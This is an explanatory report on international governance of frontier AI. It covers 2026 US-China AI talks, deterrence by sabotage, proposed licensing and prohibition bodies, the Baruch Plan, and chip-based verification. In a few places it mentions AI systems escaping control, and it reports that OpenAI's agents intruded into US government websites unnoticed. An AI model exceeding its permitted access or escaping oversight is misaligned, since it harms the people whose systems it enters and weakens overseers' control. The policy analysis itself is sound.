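Mutual restraint between the United States and China would matter most. Their governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York as part of trade negotiations, the first time those negotiations had included a dialogue on AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) that export controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda of the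 AI talks.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the White House published the results on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side. The American text announces a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text has the same two items but refers to AI rather than super intelligence, and puts the next exchange "in November".

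The two governments left open how the channel would work. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. On 17 November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television listed the gaps: which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Vague wording was one of Chayes and Chayes' main explanations for broken treaties.

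The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and did not want AI to launch major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding is wider, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

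Neither summit produced a limit on training or releasing models, a right to inspect, or a penalty. The two governments have not agreed on what holding back would mean, so neither could yet accuse the other of a breach. This is shallow cooperation, in the terms of Downs and his colleagues. It may still be useful, because an honest warning about an escaped agent would help the other country defend itself, and a habit of exchanging warnings could make later promises easier to check.

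It is unclear whether the dialogue has held its November session. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December.

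Both governments also kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China's foreign ministry welcomed the bilateral dialogue but, in contrast to Kratsios, wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

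### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could give the rival lasting dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still strike back.

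A government would begin by spying on rival projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could respond with covert sabotage and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or its power station. A government that expects this response has little to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that the superpowers were already more or less in this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable, for example by stating in advance what would trigger each response and by building data centres far from cities.

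In the repeated race, sabotage helps the deal hold by lowering q, the chance that a breach wins outright. Suppose q is 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.63. If the victim could wreck one in three of the projects that would otherwise win, q would fall to 0.6 and the deal would hold again.

The main weakness is that a government would struggle to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an attempt to reach superintelligence first might be a few months of computing in buildings that look the same whatever is running in them. The government would have to judge from patchy intelligence whether its rival was about to pull ahead. It might act too late to prevent the lead, or so early that it bombed an ordinary commercial data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Better algorithms make this judgement harder by reducing the hardware needed to reach the same capability, as does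 spreading training over several sites.

Agreed inspections would reduce the risk of such mistakes, so such a standoff might need some of the same mechanisms as a treaty. The standoff also does little to prevent accidents. Two countries that advance at the same pace have no reason to sabotage each other, yet either could lose control of the AI it builds.

### Many institutions instead of one

Other sceptics accept that governments need international institutions for AI but think several would work better than one. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose Carnegie Endowment paper predicted a patchwork, give three reasons to welcome it. Separate institutions can take on tasks as different as assessing the science, widening access to AI and setting rules for armies. Each can have its own members, so the few countries with frontier developers can meet alone on one matter while every country has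 a seat on another. And governments can start with non-binding declarations instead of waiting years for a treaty, then turn them into firmer rules later.

Klein and Patrick also see two drawbacks to a patchwork of institutions. Nobody is in charge, so institutions may duplicate each other's work while leaving gaps between them. Countries can also go forum shopping, by taking a matter to whichever body suits them or founding a rival one, and the United States and China are especially likely to. Klein and Patrick cite climate policy as one example of a patchwork that works, and cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can fragment one.

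A patchwork can include a strong institution. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, part of the climate patchwork, phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members and paid poorer members to switch to substitutes. The protocol combined the help that Chayes and Chayes recommend with the penalties that Downs and his colleagues think deep treaties need. Its task was easier than an AI authority's would be, because manufacturers were finding substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a company that gives up a frontier model may have nothing comparable to sell.

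In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but might be slow to act and hard to reform. They also saw a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, since fewer countries will sign up to stricter rules. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

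The case for a patchwork of institutions is weaker for frontier AI than for AI as a whole. If a single uncontrolled project could do the damage, a gap between institutions is dangerous in a way that overlapping advice on AI in schools is not. Frontier AI also involves a narrow set of issues and few developers, which meets part of the condition that Cihon, Maas and Kemp set.

### Whether governments will act before a crisis

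All of these schemes except deterrence assume that governments will agree to something in advance. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that they almost certainly will not. He thinks many advocates wrongly treat international governance as a coordination problem that a clever enough proposal could solve. In his view, governments lack the political incentives to agree. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and needs little from others on AI. A Chinese initiative would put off countries that depend on American chips and models. Other governments have little leverage, and the leading powers would suspect them of trying to catch up. Verification would also expose secrets that the United States and China increasingly guard.

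Another obstacle is that treaties take years to negotiate, and governments will change their minds about AI several times in that period. Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became a matter for heads of government, they reopened compromises that officials had reached, and the law almost failed.

Leicht therefore expects rivals to reach narrow agreements in a hurry, after something has gone wrong. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a naval arms race only when the British could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships. Another example is the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. Leicht recommends drafting simple proposals that governments can adopt piece by piece in an emergency, and making sure that likely mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar understand the technology.

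The summits of 2026 largely support the argument Leicht made before them. The agreements were narrow and bilateral, and they followed a summer of incidents. But they also show that incentives can shift faster than his argument allows. Stan reports that the United States proposed the alert system, even though its administration rejects global governance.

The Iranian deal also supports a reply to Leicht. Negotiators in 2015 could agree on intrusive inspections partly because the IAEA, founded in 1957, already had the trained staff and experience to carry them out. Emergency deals can therefore depend on preventive institutions that already exist, so even a modest AI agency might be worth building before anyone is willing to give it real powers.

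Another reply depends on q. Waiting for a crisis is reasonable if the first one is survivable and leaves the balance of power roughly intact, as the incidents of 2026 did. But if the first serious breach gives one side a permanent lead, or lets a system escape control for good, an agreement reached afterwards comes too late. Leicht's strategy of preparing for the aftermath would then fail even if his prediction about how governments behave is correct.

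## Proposed bodies, from licensing to monopoly

Governments that wanted an agreement quickly would have many proposals to choose from. In *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sort these into seven models by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating national policies, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, carrying out joint research, and spreading the benefits of AI. Most of these functions need only the weaker powers, to advise and set standards. The stronger powers appear mainly in the enforcement model, which has attracted especially many proposals. One of the most extreme, from Turchin and others, is for an agency "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Ownership appears among the joint research projects, a few of which would ban everyone else from doing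 the same work. Other writers start from an existing organisation, as the legal scholar Judit Bayer does with the EU.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a fairly mild scheme that could still hurt a country that refused to take part. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries and would deal with a company only if the company's government asked it to. The scheme borrows from aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It has five steps:

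1. A group of willing states founds the IAIO, which works out minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to license AI development.
3. The IAIO assesses the country. It checks both the text of the law and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
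5. In a stronger version, a country must adopt these trade bans itself before the IAIO will certify it.

Most of the licensing would happen at the second step. A company would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe its training method, data and hardware before starting. It would also need a general licence, which would depend on its security and record. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. Its operator could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

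Each government would therefore deal with its own companies if they refused to comply, and the other members would put pressure on any government that refused. This division would protect trade secrets, because foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's models. It would also leave the IAIO with only the lower powers, while states kept the powers to license and punish. Members might not need a treaty, because they would apply the pressure through their own trade laws.

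The fifth step is a clever answer to a common weakness of treaties. Members usually have to agree to punish an offender, and each would rather leave that burden to the others. Under the stronger version, every member's law would already contain the trade ban, so it would apply unless members acted together to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version is harder to launch. They also admit that if a key market left, others might follow, and the IAIO would then fall back to optional trade bans or collapse.

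The strength of the threat depends on the markets behind it. The United States, the EU and Japan together could put great pressure on a small country that didn't regulate its developers. The threat would put little pressure on the United States, because a ban on products made with American AI would cover much of what the other members' own companies make and use. The scheme also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues thought would take longer to control. It is therefore best suited to a situation where the leading governments already want to regulate their companies and need to stop other countries from undercutting them.

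### Inspection backed by control of chips

Certification relies heavily on national regulators. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes eventually sending international inspectors into data centres and using the supply of advanced chips to persuade countries to let them in. The plan combines four institutions that could grow step by step over years or decades.

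Regulation would begin with national law, which would require a company planning a very large training run to notify its government. Several governments had set the threshold for extra scrutiny near 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Over time the government could demand a risk assessment, require approval before training started, audit the data centre, and block the release of a model that failed its tests. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from accumulating the chips it needed.

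An International AI Agency would then turn the national rules into common standards and check that members followed them. It would first compare companies' conduct with their published safety policies, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors. Belfield expects this to be slow, because the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its own inspection model. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members benefit from the technology, so that joining would not bring only obligations.

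Countries that did not comply would be penalised through a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Belfield models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. A country that refused to comply could not rely on a stockpile for long, because each new generation of chips soon makes the previous one uncompetitive. A registry would record who owned each chip throughout its life, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it.

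The last institution is a joint venture in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's access and share of the work depend on what it pays. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. The largest data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would give governments a reason to share the expense. Belfield ranks the venture against private and purely national projects on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, made on the assumption that the allies would keep trusting each other and Washington.

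The four institutions support one another. National regulators develop the rules that the agency harmonises, and the agency's findings determine which countries may buy chips. Because they need chips, governments have a reason to accept inspectors and companies have a reason to obey regulators. If the joint venture moved frontier training to a few secure sites, inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

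Belfield relied partly on a US executive order to start the loop. The order required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

China is a larger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and describes a joint US-Chinese frontier project as neither feasible nor desirable. American export controls already deny China the best chips, so threatening to withhold them adds no pressure. Belfield answers that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get them back. That could be a real incentive, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under the existing controls, which suggests that losing chips is a weaker penalty than the plan needs.

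### Prohibiting superintelligence

A licensing body assumes that regulators can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California think nobody can do this for superintelligence, and that a mistake would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) therefore sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

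The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

To get approval, a country would report the run in advance and give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to agree in writing before training began. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

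Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to reach 10²². The limit would therefore make a forbidden run impractically slow for someone with one small unmonitored cluster, but it would not stop a run that only needed approval.

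The treaty would also forbid research that makes AI training more efficient, which is probably its most controversial feature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ today, and developers could reach the forbidden level without seeking approval. Each country would have to punish banned research, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in sensitive organisations. Enforcement is conceivable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it would still require governments to watch scientists far more closely than most democracies do now.

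Power in the organisation would be very uneven. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could change the treaty for everyone. Any other country that joined would accept future rules without a vote on them. The body would therefore be intergovernmental for the United States and China but supranational for most of its members. Scher and colleagues defend this imbalance as reflecting where power over AI lies.

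A country under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council called for a surprise inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The Council could then order it to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to bombing a data centre. A member with credible evidence could also take protective action itself as a last resort, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that never signed would face the same threats. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large AI clusters first.

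This is the strongest compulsion that any of the modern proposals would apply to a small country. It is much weaker against the two leaders, since either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would be restrained by the fear that the other would leave or attack, so the treaty is at its centre a self-enforcing agreement between two rivals, and its text includes deterrence by sabotage. The Council would mainly help them monitor each other and act together against everyone else.

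Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They also list its drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers.

The draft treaty polices training much more closely than the use of finished models, because Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 could do much to advance AI research themselves. They warned that if later models could, governments would have to control their use too, which would require more invasive checks. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so a treaty drafted today would probably need those checks from the start.

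Political support for prohibition grew in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Later that month, Miotti urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, brought experience of international institutions to the debate. The chemical weapons treaty allows the kind of surprise inspection that the MIRI draft copies. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, which suggests that a right to demand inspections can go unused when using it amounts to a serious accusation.

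Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because no state would benefit from a technology that nobody could control. If leaders believed this, the treaty would need good inspection more than heavy punishment, but many do not yet. Governments might more easily accept a narrower demand from The Elders, a group of former world leaders that includes Robinson, to forbid fully automated self-improvement in AI unless people can monitor it and, if necessary, halt it.

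### A single laboratory for the world

A prohibition leaves open who may build superintelligence if researchers later learn how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the ban they propose. Others would set up such a project from the start and give it a monopoly.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions*, MAGIC would run the world's only advanced AI facility and release discoveries only after showing that they were safe. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other training above a compute limit, but companies could still make narrower systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not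 address how governments would agree on the moratorium or enforce it, and without enforcement MAGIC would not have a monopoly.

Military history provides another argument for a monopoly. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager found no clear record of major powers giving up a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had thousands of nuclear ones. If governments see advanced AI as a decisive weapon with no substitute, a simple ban would require something that great powers may never have done. The three researchers therefore considered an international monopoly, under which states would share the technology instead of giving it up. Supporters of prohibition can reply that a weapon that destroys its owner is useless, so the historical record does not apply. That reply again depends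 on leaders accepting that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

A monopoly would end the race among its members, but it would also give thieves and spies a single target, and a government that seized the facility would have no competitor. The monopoly might also lack a clear task. The Manhattan Project had the single goal of building an atomic bomb, whereas AI researchers disagree about what safety means, as the critics Kaushik and Korda point out. Daniel Dewey, who suggested a monopoly over hazardous AI development, conceded that it might be politically impossible.

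### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have seriously negotiated over a monopoly of this kind only once, for atomic energy. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly created an atomic energy commission in its first resolution. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs.

David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, chaired the group of American advisers who had to work out what to propose. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its owners' intentions, and a government could switch to weapons whenever it chose. The group therefore wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry. Anyone else who ran a uranium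 enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. An Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, and owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would have licensed and inspected safer uses, such as research and medicine, and done its own research so that it knew more than any violator. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only once the control system was working.

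Baruch went beyond the advisers by demanding swift and certain penalties for violators, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Security Council was the obvious body to impose penalties, but any of its five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto action. A great power could therefore seize the Authority's plants on its territory and then block its own punishment. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the advisers' work, thought this was a mistake. He believed that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules, and that the demand gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse.

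The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, and each would punish offenders under its own laws. The veto would remain. The plan would have disarmed the United States without providing a reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic international inspections, but it still rejected international ownership.

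At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, because an authority that did not cover the Soviet Union could not do its job. The talks continued until the commission reported a deadlock in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The two sides disagreed over the order of steps for substantive as well as tactical reasons. The American plan would have frozen the Soviet bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons for an uncertain period, and would have brought foreign managers and inspectors into a closed country. The Authority would probably have had a pro-American majority. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might well have rejected any offer. But the United States did little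 to find out. Baruch would not bargain over the veto, the United States exploded two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and on 1 August President Harry Truman signed a law that kept nuclear secrets even from American allies.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is strongest at the production stage. Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both require large, expensive and conspicuous facilities. Belfield points out that the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. An authority could therefore control who trains the largest models at least as easily as the IAEA tracks uranium, as long as such training needs rare hardware.

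The comparison with uranium mostly fails after training. Unlike enriched uranium, a finished model is a file that someone can copy and send abroad, and as Trager and colleagues note, running a model takes much less computing than building one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the hardware needed for a given AI ability, whereas a bomb still needs about as much uranium as before. An authority would therefore have to intervene before or during training, because it might never recover a leaked model.

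AI is also far more useful in ordinary life than nuclear technology. In 1946 there was no private nuclear industry for an authority to take over, but a monopoly on frontier AI would take over the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies. Kaushik and Korda compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". This objection, like the case for a patchwork of institutions, is weaker against rules for frontier AI alone.

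The nuclear system also had time that an AI authority might not have. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. The NPT gave it a central role in 1968, but it didn't adopt stronger rules for finding undeclared activities until 1997. The system's record is good by the standards of arms control. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the NPT and North Korea withdrew from it, but there are far fewer nuclear powers than many people once feared. Scher and colleagues, though, consider one superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so by their standard a system that let four countries through would have failed. Someone worried mainly about criminals or accidents could accept an imperfect record and would find the IAEA a more encouraging model.

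In one respect, the politics of an AI agreement look less discouraging than those of 1946. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union, which did not have the bomb, to give up its chance of catching up with the United States, which did. The two countries limited their missiles only in 1972, when they were roughly equal. American and Chinese AI developers are already close, so a freeze would not leave either side helpless. But Washington may still want to keep even a small lead, as Trump has said openly. The two sides would also have to agree on the order of steps, as in 1946, because each would want to see the other's data centres before stopping its own training runs.

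### The proposals compared

Most of the modern proposals would make a country obey by withholding something it wants, usually trade or chips. Only the MIRI draft adds the threat of force.

| Proposal | Strongest powers | Members | Means of compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO, from Trager and colleagues | To set standards and assess countries; states license and punish | Any willing states | Loss of trade in AI products and possibly chips |
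| International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, from Belfield | To inspect; states license and punish | The United States and its allies, probably without China | Loss of advanced chips |
| Allied joint venture, also from Belfield | To own and run frontier projects, without a legal monopoly | The United States, its allies and Western companies | None of its own; the chip agreement would restrain outsiders |
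| MIRI draft treaty, from Scher and colleagues | To license, forbid and punish | The United States and China in charge, open to all states | Sanctions, surrender of chips, sabotage and military force |
| MAGIC | To own and run the only advanced AI laboratory | States that sign | A moratorium that members enforce, by means not yet specified |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | To own, license, inspect and punish | All major powers, including the Soviet Union | Penalties that no state could veto |

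## How the body would know what developers are doing

All the proposals in the last section fail if developers can break the rules unnoticed. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For frontier AI, it would have five steps. Developers would declare their chips, data centres and large training runs. The authority would then count the chips, inspect the sites and test the models. Finally, companies would report any incidents.

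### Why most plans start from chips

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties of compute that help a regulator: large training runs need conspicuous sites, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and regulators can count operations. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made reasonably advanced chips, so an authority could start by recording chips as they leave the factory.

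Large sites also need a lot of electricity. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 17.5 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small town. The operator has to arrange that supply with a power company, and infrared satellite images can show the site's heat.

A rule based on compute can also apply before training begins, because the developer already knows roughly how much compute the run will take. By contrast, Belfield points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

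### What the authority learns at each step

A declaration gives the authority a statement to check and makes a false statement itself a breach, but it doesn't reveal what the developer left out. Most existing rules require nothing beyond a declaration. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent way to verify them.

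The authority would count chips by comparing chipmakers' sales with customs data and data centres' records. If a country has bought 100,000 chips and its data centres declare 80,000, someone has to account for the other 20,000. Usage records also show the most computing a site could have done, but not its purpose, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate.

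Software can pick out AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it. Even honest operators would set off many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs.

On-site inspectors can match serial numbers to a register, look for signs of tampering and compare a data centre's logs with the declared runs. This needs no new technology, but it takes many people, and each visit covers only a short period. Belfield describes how an auditor could check between visits by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's work stays private.

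Inspectors could also check the training itself. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would rerun a few stretches of training to see whether each leads to the next saved copy. A match is evidence that the declared training produced the model, but it doesn't show that the developer trained no other model elsewhere.

Model tests measure danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a test in which novices attempt simulated versions of key steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If many more people succeed with the model than without it, the model has a dangerous ability. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because other users might get more out of it.

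Incident reports cover what happens outside the tests. They can warn other countries and expose mistakes at the earlier steps, but incidents can go unreported. OpenAI could not have reported its agents' intrusions into US government websites at the time, because it had not noticed them.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. An international authority could do the same, but it would also have to trust governments.

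### Which hardware methods work today

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level methods by how close they are to practical use. Some of them would enforce rules as well as monitor compliance.

| Readiness | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' records, power monitoring, trade data, site inspections | They give only a rough idea of what the chips are doing |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of advanced chips, identity checks on cloud customers, software that locates chips | Providers and countries would have to share information |
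| Needs research and has no working prototype | Secure operation counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches | No one has shown that they withstand an owner determined to cheat |
| Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically | Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, or what happens if one party does not respond |

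To locate a chip, a computer at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such computers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

Counting operations securely is much harder. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to withstand an owner who wants to hide something. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in 2027, the counters would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035. Ansari thinks that at some point between 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing could become too dispersed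 for governments to impose such a design, which leaves almost no time to spare. These dates are rough, and secret work by governments or chipmakers may be further along.

The methods most useful for a treaty are therefore mostly the least mature. All of them can be evaded, particularly by a government that controls both the site and its staff. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence if a state interferes with its own chips.

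Overlapping checks would help. If three independent checks each had an even chance of detecting a breach, the chance that all three would miss it would be one in eight. But a government able to evade one check might well evade the others, so the real chance of missing a breach would be higher.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material, seal it in a container and check later whether the seal is intact. For each site, they add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find. A gap larger than the measurement error needs an explanation. They also know how much material matters, because the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might make a bomb.

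An AI authority could keep the same kind of records for chips, but it would still have to find out what the chips had computed. A chip looks the same after permitted work as after forbidden work, whereas a secret enrichment plant can leave particles that inspectors pick up by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often mention that AI is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that differences can be instructive too, because they can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI. Mauricio Baker, one of the more hopeful researchers, argued that with some preparation the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has overcome. Much of that preparation, particularly on chips, has not yet been done.

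### How to estimate a model's training compute

Many AI rules apply only above a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

A simple rule gives a good estimate for the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

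Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in this calculation.

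| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Below both thresholds |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below both thresholds |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Between the thresholds |

An inspector can check such an estimate against the hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 25,000 would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, reaching 10²⁵ in less than 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116. If a company declares a run of 10²⁵ operations but its cluster was training for four months, the declared total does not match the training time. The formula leaves out later stages of training, which have grown in importance, so an authority would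 need an agreed way to count those too.

DeepSeek-V3 is the base of DeepSeek-R1, the model that briefly matched the best American one in February 2025. It was well below both thresholds.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

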